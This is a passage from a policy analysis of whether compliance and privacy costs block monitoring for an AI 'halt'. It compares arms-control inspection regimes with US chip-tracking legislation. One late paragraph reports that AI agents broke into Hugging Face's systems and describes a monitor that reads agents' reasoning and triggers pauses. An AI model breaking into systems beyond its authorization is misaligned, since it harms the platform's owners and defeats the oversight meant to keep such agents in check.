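Trade secrets are harder to protect in biology than in chemistry. Roger Majak of the Commerce Department told the House hearing that a chemical firm's secret might be a single catalyst, which it can easily keep from inspectors, while a biotechnology firm's secret may be the genetic material of a living organism. Anyone who took a sample could grow more of it, so Majak ruled out sampling. Inspectors would also have had trouble finding evidence by other means, because a modern plant can sterilize its equipment within hours.

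The drug industry accepted some kinds of inspection. In a joint paper written during the negotiations, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the industry's trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), supported annual declarations and challenge investigations. They disagreed about visits to facilities that nobody had accused of anything. FAS considered these visits essential, while PhRMA thought the risk to the industry's secrets outweighed their value. In 1998 PhRMA had also warned of damage to firms' reputations and of regulatory expenses that would raise medicine prices, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*.

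Trade secrets probably did not decide the matter by themselves. Rosenberg points out in *Allergic Reaction* that Mahley had told Congress in September 2000 that negotiators could protect confidential information and that the effect on American facilities "should be manageable". The draft was also less intrusive than the chemical treaty, because inspectors could not take samples on ordinary visits and the host country controlled their access. Rosenberg accuses American officials of encouraging the industry's complaints and hiding other concerns behind them. She was campaigning for the protocol, and outsiders can hardly check a claim about officials' motives. But Mahley's argument about effectiveness would have applied even if inspectors had kept every secret.

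Biodefense secrecy seems to have mattered at least as much. The United States had the largest biodefense program of any country in the talks, and the Pentagon did not want declarations to reveal gaps in its defenses. About six weeks after Mahley's speech, journalists revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefense projects, which a full declaration might have exposed.

Confidentiality contributed to the protocol's failure in two ways. Firms and defense agencies objected to inspections, and the changes made to satisfy them left a protocol that was easier to dismiss as ineffective. Rosenberg says that American negotiators had insisted on exemptions for biodefense sites and on weaker rules for visits, and that officials then complained that the draft was too weak. Some of these concessions also met the demands of American biotechnology firms.

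Other governments might not have completed the protocol either. By Pearson and colleagues' count, more than 50 of about 55 negotiating states supported the draft as a basis for agreement. However, the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* argues that hard-line non-aligned countries wanted a protocol no more than Washington did. If they expected the United States to reject the draft, they could support it with little risk of being bound by it. Some people in the industry also thought monitoring could work. The preface to CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004) describes American industry experts who had worked out an inspection method to counter the view that effective monitoring must compromise trade secrets.

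### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the largest of these inspection systems. Its safeguards check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites and other locations. Nuclear Engineering International reports that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. That is about 11 days per site.

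The IAEA's *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027* puts the whole agency's operating budget at €436.1 million. If verification takes about two-fifths of that, it costs some €174 million a year, or €134,000 per site. Member states pay this bill, though not always on time, so governments can accept monitoring in principle and still leave it short of money. In the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, the EU complains that €124.2 million, almost a third of the dues for 2025, was still outstanding.

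Operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, report through their governments, and accommodate inspectors, cameras and seals. The standard safeguards agreement caps routine inspection of a reactor at a sixth of an inspector's working year, or 50 days. Supplying two escorts for all 50 days, at the $118 an hour used earlier, would cost the operator about $94,000, which is very little for a nuclear power station. Plants that handle plutonium receive much more inspection.

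Inspectors must also protect what they learn. A text on Iran reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) calls on the IAEA to "take every precaution" with commercial secrets and to avoid hampering economic development. The Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that the agency introduced in 1997, lets inspectors visit places beyond those where a country has declared nuclear material. In return, a government can insist on "managed access", which lets it hide sensitive equipment or restrict the inspectors' route as long as they can still answer their question. Energy Jobline (2025) counts 31 states that had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in 2024 but no Additional Protocol in force.

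The countries with nuclear weapons accept much less. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items. The system works mainly because countries that have given up nuclear weapons let inspectors confirm it. Even in those countries, access depends on politics. The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict, and by June it had resumed only a routine inspection at the Bushehr power station (IAEA, 2026).

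### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and several of them, including the United States, China and India, have not. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that the United States might need tests to keep its weapons reliable, and that other countries could hide very small explosions.

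The monitoring system operates anyway. The treaty provides for 337 facilities, most of them stations that detect shock waves in the ground, oceans and air or sample the air for radioactive particles. More than 300 are in place, and member states pay roughly $130 million a year for the whole organization that runs them. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. The United States helps pay for the network although it is not a party to the treaty.

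Governments found this monitoring easier to accept than the ban, but it places an unusually small burden on them. The stations are outside weapons laboratories and do not reveal private firms' secrets, and their data also help with tsunami warnings. The treaty's intrusive measure, on-site inspection of a suspected test, cannot be used until the treaty enters into force.

An earlier attempt to ban all nuclear tests failed largely because of a dispute over on-site inspections, and money had little to do with it. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow up to three inspections a year, while the United States wanted at least seven. The Soviet Union feared espionage, and the United States doubted that it could tell underground tests from earthquakes without inspections. They settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. Each side could monitor compliance from outside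 the other's territory.

### Sorting the four cases

| Case | Monitoring | Commitment | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Accepted | Accepted | Limited inspections, and trade penalties for staying out |
| Nuclear safeguards | Accepted, but lightest in nuclear-armed states | Accepted by most states, on unequal terms | Most countries had given up nuclear weapons |
| Test ban | Remote network accepted, on-site inspections not yet available | Not in force | The military value of keeping the option to test |
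| Biological weapons | Rejected | Accepted since 1972 | Doubts about effectiveness, biodefense secrecy and trade secrets |

The financial cost of inspection did not decide any of the four outcomes. The risk of exposing secrets mattered more, especially in biology, but governments guarded their own secrets at least as closely as those of firms. At the House hearing, Susan Koch of the Pentagon testified that the department had spent about $26 million supporting chemical inspections in just over two years. American industry now reports far less, $250,000 a year. Bailey told the Senate that preparing one facility at Lawrence Livermore for an inspection would cost $250,000.

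Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and these four are not a random sample, because negotiators produced a text in each. Proposals that governments dropped early because inspection looked too burdensome leave little record, so the table probably understates how often the burden is decisive. The monitoring that states accepted was also light. The chemical treaty costs American firms $894,000 a year, less than a thousandth of one percent of the $365 billion in sales that Webber cited in 1997. The light package for AI chips would cost a large cloud firm 0.05 to 0.09% of its rental value, a share at least about 200 times as large. The chemical industry's consent is therefore weak evidence of how firms would respond to the heavy package.

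### What carries over to AI chips

The number of sites is manageable if the threshold for inspection is high. Suppose the five largest owners keep 50,000 chips at each site and everyone else keeps 10,000, as the large cloud firm and the neocloud did in the estimate of the combined bill. The 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count would then occupy about 870 sites, fewer than the IAEA already covers. But if 5% of the chips were in clusters of 100, those clusters alone would add about 10,000 sites. The draft halt treaty, with its limit of 16 H100s, would face the problem Mahley described in biology unless owners moved their chips into larger facilities.

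Resident inspectors would be a much bigger change. Keeping two inspectors on site around the clock would take 730 inspector-days a year at each facility, compared with the IAEA's average of 11. International monitors have kept such a schedule at American plants that destroy chemical weapons, but those plants belong to a weapons program and have no customers who might leave.

Counting chips resembles nuclear accounting because an inspector can compare serial numbers with a register. Checking what the chips do is more like biological inspection, since an operator can replace a forbidden job with a permitted one even faster than a drug plant can sterilize its equipment. A model's weights also resemble a microbial strain, because anyone who takes a copy has the whole product. Inspectors of AI work would therefore need to do their checks without taking samples away, for example in the secure facilities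 that Baker and colleagues describe.

The chemical treaty shows that private ownership need not prevent an agreement. Governments could offer AI firms a similar bargain, in which only monitored companies could buy the newest chips. Under its remote-access rule, the Bureau already threatens some data centers with future export restrictions. But chemical companies had no business in chemical weapons, and the United States had already decided to destroy its own stockpile, so both gave up almost nothing under the ban itself. A halt would stop AI developers from doing some of their most valuable work. The nuclear bargain is also a poor guide to a US-China agreement, because nuclear-armed states were not subject to full inspection, whereas a halt would need to cover the two leading AI powers first.

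Shared data centers have no close equivalent in the earlier treaties. A chemical company knows which of its pipes to cover before inspectors arrive, but a cloud provider would also have to protect customers whose work it cannot see. Many of those customers would want a say in what inspectors could examine. If the neocloud's 40 large customers each needed ten hours of a manager's time before a visit, preparation would cost about $47,000, roughly four times what a chemical firm reports for an entire inspection.

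## Are compliance and privacy costs the main political obstacle to halt readiness?

No industry was asked to give up its main business in any of the four earlier cases, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. American politics since 2025 provides more direct evidence, because Congress and two administrations have argued over several schemes to track AI chips or restrict their sale.

The claim that monitoring costs are the main obstacle rests on five premises:

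1. A government can be ready to halt AI only if monitoring already runs in ordinary times.
2. Monitoring costs money and secrecy now, and the firms and customers who lose by it know who they are.
3. The benefits are distant, uncertain and spread over everyone.
4. Those who pay have enough influence to block the monitoring.
5. Deciding to halt costs nothing until a government does it, so nobody has to fight over that decision yet.

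In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little. A chip maker that might lose foreign customers is therefore more likely to hire lobbyists than a citizen whose risk of dying in an AI disaster would fall slightly.

### What could lie dormant

Some parts of an off switch have to run in advance, but many could wait for a crisis if governments and firms prepared them properly.

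| Part | What has to exist beforehand | What could wait |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A statute and a chain of command | Orders to particular firms |
| Chip registry | Sellers' and owners' own records | Collecting and merging them |
| Customer identification | Verified files at each provider | Reports to the government |
| Location checks | Firmware that can sign a reply | Landmarks and pings |
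| Workload checks | Stored telemetry and a tested classifier | Running the classifier and following up alerts |
| Inspections | Trained inspectors with security clearance | Visits |

The registry loses the most value if it isn't updated. If computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a list misses about a tenth of the world's capacity after one month, a quarter after three months, and 45% after six. Quarterly updates would be a compromise. A government could also leave the records with the firms and collect them when it needs them. That would work for honest owners, but the records would miss resold or smuggled chips, which the government would also need to find to enforce a halt.

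Workload checks would become much cheaper. If the government maintained one classifier for everyone and the neocloud with 20,000 chips only had to store its telemetry, this would cost the neocloud about $5,000 a year at the storage price used earlier. Maintaining its own classifier and following up alerts all year would cost between $220,000 and $1.4 million. Customers would also be less exposed because no official would read the logs in ordinary times, although there would be more logs for a thief to steal.

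A monitoring system that nobody has used may fail during a halt. Workload classifiers produce many false alerts, and if officials first discovered this during a halt, they would be stopping innocent customers' jobs. A week-long annual drill would expose many such faults for about a fiftieth of the cost of following up alerts all year.

Even with drills, dormant monitoring would not reveal a secret cluster under construction or give a rival government continuing assurance. An installed but unused function in a chip is also what foreign buyers fear most. China's regulator questioned Nvidia about possible hidden functions in the H20, not about any monitoring that had taken place. Keeping monitoring dormant therefore lowers costs but could increase distrust.

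The first premise is partly true. A domestic halt would need live or frequently updated records of where chips are and who rents them. Much of the more expensive and intrusive monitoring could stay switched off until a government needed it. An agreement between rivals would need more of it running.

### Who pays, who gains and who can say no

Firms pay for monitoring now, but some expect to gain from it. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter to congressional leaders from six companies that support location checks on exported chips. The companies predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets. They reason that officials who can see where chips go will be more willing to approve exports.

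A chip registry that would help with a halt in ten years can also help catch smugglers this year, so politicians with no interest in a halt may still vote for parts of the monitoring system. This weakens the argument that monitoring has concentrated costs but diffuse benefits.

Firms that would pay for monitoring have had mixed success in blocking it. Nvidia helped defeat one chip bill in 2025 but has not stopped three others in 2026.

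The prospect of a halt can cost chip owners money even before one happens. At $2 per chip-hour, the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count would rent for about $354 billion a year. The heavy monitoring package would cost at most $8.3 billion a year, or 2.3% of that. If owners believed that building an off switch raised the yearly chance of a year-long shutdown of all these chips by 2.3 percentage points, their expected yearly loss would rise by about the same amount. An increase of only about a tenth of a percentage point would match the cost of the light package, which is $240 million to $450 million a year.

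These figures overstate the owners' losses, because idle chips use less electricity and a halt might stop only training. If the real loss were a fifth as large, the increase in the probability of a halt would have to be five times as large to produce the same expected loss. Even then, a firm that thinks the light package makes a halt slightly more likely has more reason to worry about the halt than about the cost of complying.

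### Rival explanations

If firms oppose monitoring for that reason, they oppose the halt itself, so reimbursing their compliance costs would not win them over. Four other explanations compete with monitoring costs, and each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Cost and exposure of monitoring | Firms mind cheap, private methods much less than expensive, intrusive ones |
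| Fear that having the means makes a halt likelier | Firms object even to monitoring that is free and exposes no secrets |
| Revenue at stake in a halt | Firms fight limits on sales or training harder than reporting duties |
| Rivalry with China | Politicians support monitoring that hinders China and reject whatever might slow American developers |
| Disbelief in the danger | Few officials propose halt readiness, so few firms need to oppose it |
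| Distrust between governments | States refuse monitoring that a rival controls, even if it is cheap |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Chinese officials may distrust American tracking while American officials doubt that AI is dangerous enough to justify a halt.

### The Chip Security Act

The best-documented test is the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, introduced it in May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties introduced their version on May 15.

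The original House text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It also told the department to consider stronger mechanisms. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, these included ways to verify a chip's workload, slow the chip down, or disable it with a kill switch.

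Industry groups objected that July, asking Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it legislated, Transformer reported. That month, the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring location verification. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 15, extended the first deadline to a year and listed on-site audits and company certifications as alternatives to pings.

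The industry made its main public objection on March 3, 2026, in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). The association's president, John Neuffer, said members were committed to export controls but could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He called the mechanisms complex and costly, and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips. About three weeks later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

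In June, the bill's House sponsor proposed adding a later version to the annual defense bill. The text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, put forward would work as follows:

1. Commerce begins assessing possible mechanisms and their costs on the day the Act becomes law, and reports to Congress within 210 days.
2. It proposes regulations within 270 days and issues a final rule within a year.
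3. Under the rule, advanced chips that go to a foreign country, or change hands inside one, need a security mechanism. This can be an on-site audit, an attestation by an American company that keeps control of the chips, a ping, or another method that Commerce accepts.
4. Commerce may keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and may require firms to supply the information.
5. Commerce reports on stronger mechanisms within two years, and may require them up to two years after that assessment.

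Commerce could also waive requirements that placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, subject to other conditions and 30 days' notice to Congress.

The text had become weaker in a little over a year:

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within a year, as far as Commerce's recommendations support them |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory within 180 days | Optional, in a rule due within a year |
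| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional |
| Workload verification | Commerce had to study it | Not mentioned |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, noticed several of these changes in the version the House committee passed in March and assumed that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association caused them. That is plausible, since longer deadlines and optional duties suit the industry, but it is only an assumption. The March version still made reports compulsory, so the bill continued to soften after the unanimous vote.

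Supporters and opponents also disagree about kill switches. The CAIS Action Fund describes the Act as explicitly forbidding them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly describes a prohibition on features that could disable a chip without due process. The clause in the June 2026 text is narrower than a ban. Under it, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chip maker could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and a neighboring clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

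In July, the Act became one of three chip bills that senators planned to fold into the defense bill. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its defense bill 219 to 206 on July 22, while the Senate's version stalled, according to MeriTalk.

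The industry's argument about feasibility then weakened. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarizes a November interview with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Act. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about his account. On November 30, the company announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use its own tracking software.

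Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott first signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed to join the defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's prospects are good. As of December 4, however, negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

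### What the Act's opponents were protecting

The industry's complaints about cost support the claim, but the known costs of location checks are too small to explain much resistance. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that a basic software scheme would cost less than $1 million. According to Faisal, Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in a single recent quarter. Losing 1% of one such quarter's sales to buyers' distrust would cost the company $24 million.

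The industry's other concern, foreign buyers' trust, therefore matters more financially. It also makes it harder to judge whether costs are the main political obstacle, because a lost sale can count as a cost of monitoring. Costs explain little of the opposition to the Act if they include only compliance work and equipment, but much more if they also include the chip maker's lost sales to foreign customers who object to losing privacy.

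If Foster's account is accurate, feasibility was not a serious obstacle for Nvidia. The association may still have been honest, because it represents many firms, and a method that Nvidia can use may be difficult for a smaller company. Foster wants the bill to pass, which is a reason for caution, but Nvidia's decision to impose tracking on its own customers makes his account more believable. That decision also suggests that Nvidia can tolerate monitoring when it runs the software and its customers do most of the work.

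The association's statement doesn't mention a halt. Opponents did worry about what location checks might lead to, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed to later steps in the original bill, including a kill switch. They were concerned that someone might disable particular chips, which is different from fearing that governments might stop frontier training everywhere. Firms could hold that second fear privately, but they would have little reason to announce it when cost and cybersecurity are easier arguments to make.

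Some supporters of chip tracking do connect it to a halt. Rehman, who wants a treaty to pause AI, argued that Commerce's record of chip locations should be compulsory because it could be "super useful for treaty verification later". A firm that suspected that chip tracking was a step toward a halt would therefore have some evidence.

The usual case for the Act is very different. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues from Chinese weapons, human rights abuses and America's lead in computing. The Fund's sister organization, the Center for AI Safety, published a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Fund's decision not to use that risk in its case suggests that it expected arguments about China to win more votes in Congress. This is consistent with both rivalry with China and disbelief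 in the extinction risk as obstacles to halt readiness.

### Why the AI diffusion rule fell

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule initially looks like better evidence that compliance costs can block monitoring. The rule exempted a small group of close allies from its caps on chip imports and required companies that wanted to build beyond the caps in other countries to accept security and reporting conditions.

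On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule, which included monitoring. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with new regulatory requirements, and would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to a second tier.

But the rule also limited sales, which could cost far more than monitoring. At 2025 prices, sellers would have lost about $310 million in sales for every 10,000 H100s that a capped country wanted but could not import. A neocloud with 20,000 chips would pay at most $740,000 a year for the whole light monitoring package. Nvidia, which publicly attacked the rule from the start, had much more to lose from the caps than from the reporting.

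The administration's later choices support the same conclusion. It had removed the caps on friendly countries but was still willing to impose monitoring. Two months after dropping the rule, it called for exploring location verification in the AI Action Plan. In November 2026, it issued the remote-access rule, which requires data centers to investigate who owns their customers. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, told Transformer in 2025 that White House policy had shifted toward protecting American chip firms' market share.

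In 2025, industry fought another limit on sales, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to countries such as China. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote to congressional leaders that September to express "serious concerns" about the act. Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove it from that year's defense bill.

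While questioning an opponent at the Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, the act's sponsor, Jim Banks, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight it. If the figure is right, Nvidia spent several times as much fighting a limit on sales as a basic location-checking scheme is estimated to cost. Federal lobbying disclosures could not show the company's motive, because they list the bills a lobbyist worked on but not the client's reasons.

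The company's influence was also limited. The two bills advancing with the Chip Security Act threaten far more revenue than location checks do, and they have progressed just as far. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so. Those who would bear the cost of a measure have usually delayed or weakened it and, with the president's support, have sometimes blocked it.

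### The purpose, or who pays?

American politicians have shown they will accept monitoring aimed at China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a liberal Democrat, supports all three chip bills alongside conservative Republicans such as Banks. In May 2026, the Heritage Foundation, which opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, published *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a defense of the Chip Security Act. Dorsey argued that companies would only have to detect and report possible diversions, without giving up proprietary information or customer data.

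The amount of money involved cannot explain why monitoring of American developers has had less political success than location checks on exported chips. The Bureau's September 2024 reporting scheme for developers would have cost no more than about $785,000 a year, based on the Bureau's own count of hours, but it never became a final rule. Location checks would probably cost more, and Congress is close to requiring them.

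Purpose might explain it, but so might who bears the burden. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States. The remote-access rule also exempts companies with American headquarters from its extra license requirement for five countries. Both measures place most of the continuing burden on foreign data-center operators and their customers, who do not vote in American elections.

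Separating the two explanations requires a measure that was aimed at foreign threats but cost American operators money. The closest example is the Bureau's January 2024 customer-identification proposal, which would have required American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The proposal stalled, which suggests that it matters who pays. This is weak evidence, though, because the proposal covered the whole cloud industry and came from an administration that was about to leave office.

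The three bills in Congress are evidence on the other side. To hinder China, lawmakers in both parties are prepared to make Nvidia, an American company, adapt its products and risk losing sales abroad. That goal evidently outweighs the objections of American chip makers, at least for now. But nothing in the record shows that Congress would impose similar monitoring on data centers in Virginia or Texas.

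The Chip Security Act would clearly cover only a small part of the computing capacity a government would need to find in a halt. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in the United States and 15% in China. The Act would not apply to chips in the United States, and chips that China made or smuggled in would not respond to its pings. That leaves roughly a tenth of world capacity, and even there the Act would miss chips exported before its rules took effect. These shares are approximate and will have changed.

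Rivalry with China therefore wins votes for tracking chips abroad, but it also gives politicians a reason to avoid domestic controls that might slow American developers, and to distrust any halt that China might secretly break. According to Transformer, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned in 2025 that location verification makes sense as policy only while Washington wants to restrict China's access to chips. An agreement with China to halt AI together could remove the main argument that won support for tracking, just when both governments most needed tracking.

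Distrust would then become the larger problem. Beijing has condemned the American bills and discouraged some purchases of a chip it suspected of containing hidden controls. Neither reaction was about the cost of compliance. Location checks run by an American agency cost little, but they would give China no information about chips in the United States, so it would have little reason to accept them as verification of a halt.

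### What people have said about a halt itself

None of the American measures described here was meant to prepare for a halt, so affected firms have had no direct chance to defeat such a measure in a legislature over monitoring costs. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want an off switch, already accept that the political will for a halt is missing.

President Trump has talked about stopping dangerous robots. According to Axios, he said people would "always have something to stop them" and added, "We'll have a little gear." The comment was offhand and hardly a statement of policy, but it suggests a reason for inaction other than cost or hostility, the assumption that a way to stop AI will be available when somebody needs it. Axios points out that AI has no red button, partly because strong systems run across many computers.

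AI companies are building ways to stop their own systems. OpenAI overhauled its response procedures after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Axios reports. A monitoring system reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. If staff don't identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, they must pause the activity. OpenAI eventually wants to automate shutdowns in severe cases.

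This monitoring is continuous and fairly intrusive, and OpenAI pays for it. The company evidently does not find the expense prohibitive when it keeps the data and decides when to stop. That weakens the argument about compliance costs but not the one about privacy, because internal monitoring reveals nothing to a government or a competitor. Sam Altman was more open to outside checks when he supported an international agency to verify compute, but his support did not commit OpenAI to any particular inspection.

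Public opinion does not look like the main barrier to a halt. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. However, the Institute campaigns for such limits, and people often support a restriction in a survey without caring enough to vote on it. The 64% figure also doesn't measure whether people would accept a chip registry, customer checks or inspectors in the meantime. To measure that, a pollster would have to describe the monitoring and its price, then ask separately whether people support having the means to halt and whether they support using them.

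Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, which would require a license to operate advanced GPUs. If the requirement covers American data centers, members who voted to track chips in Malaysia would have to decide whether they want comparable controls in their own districts.
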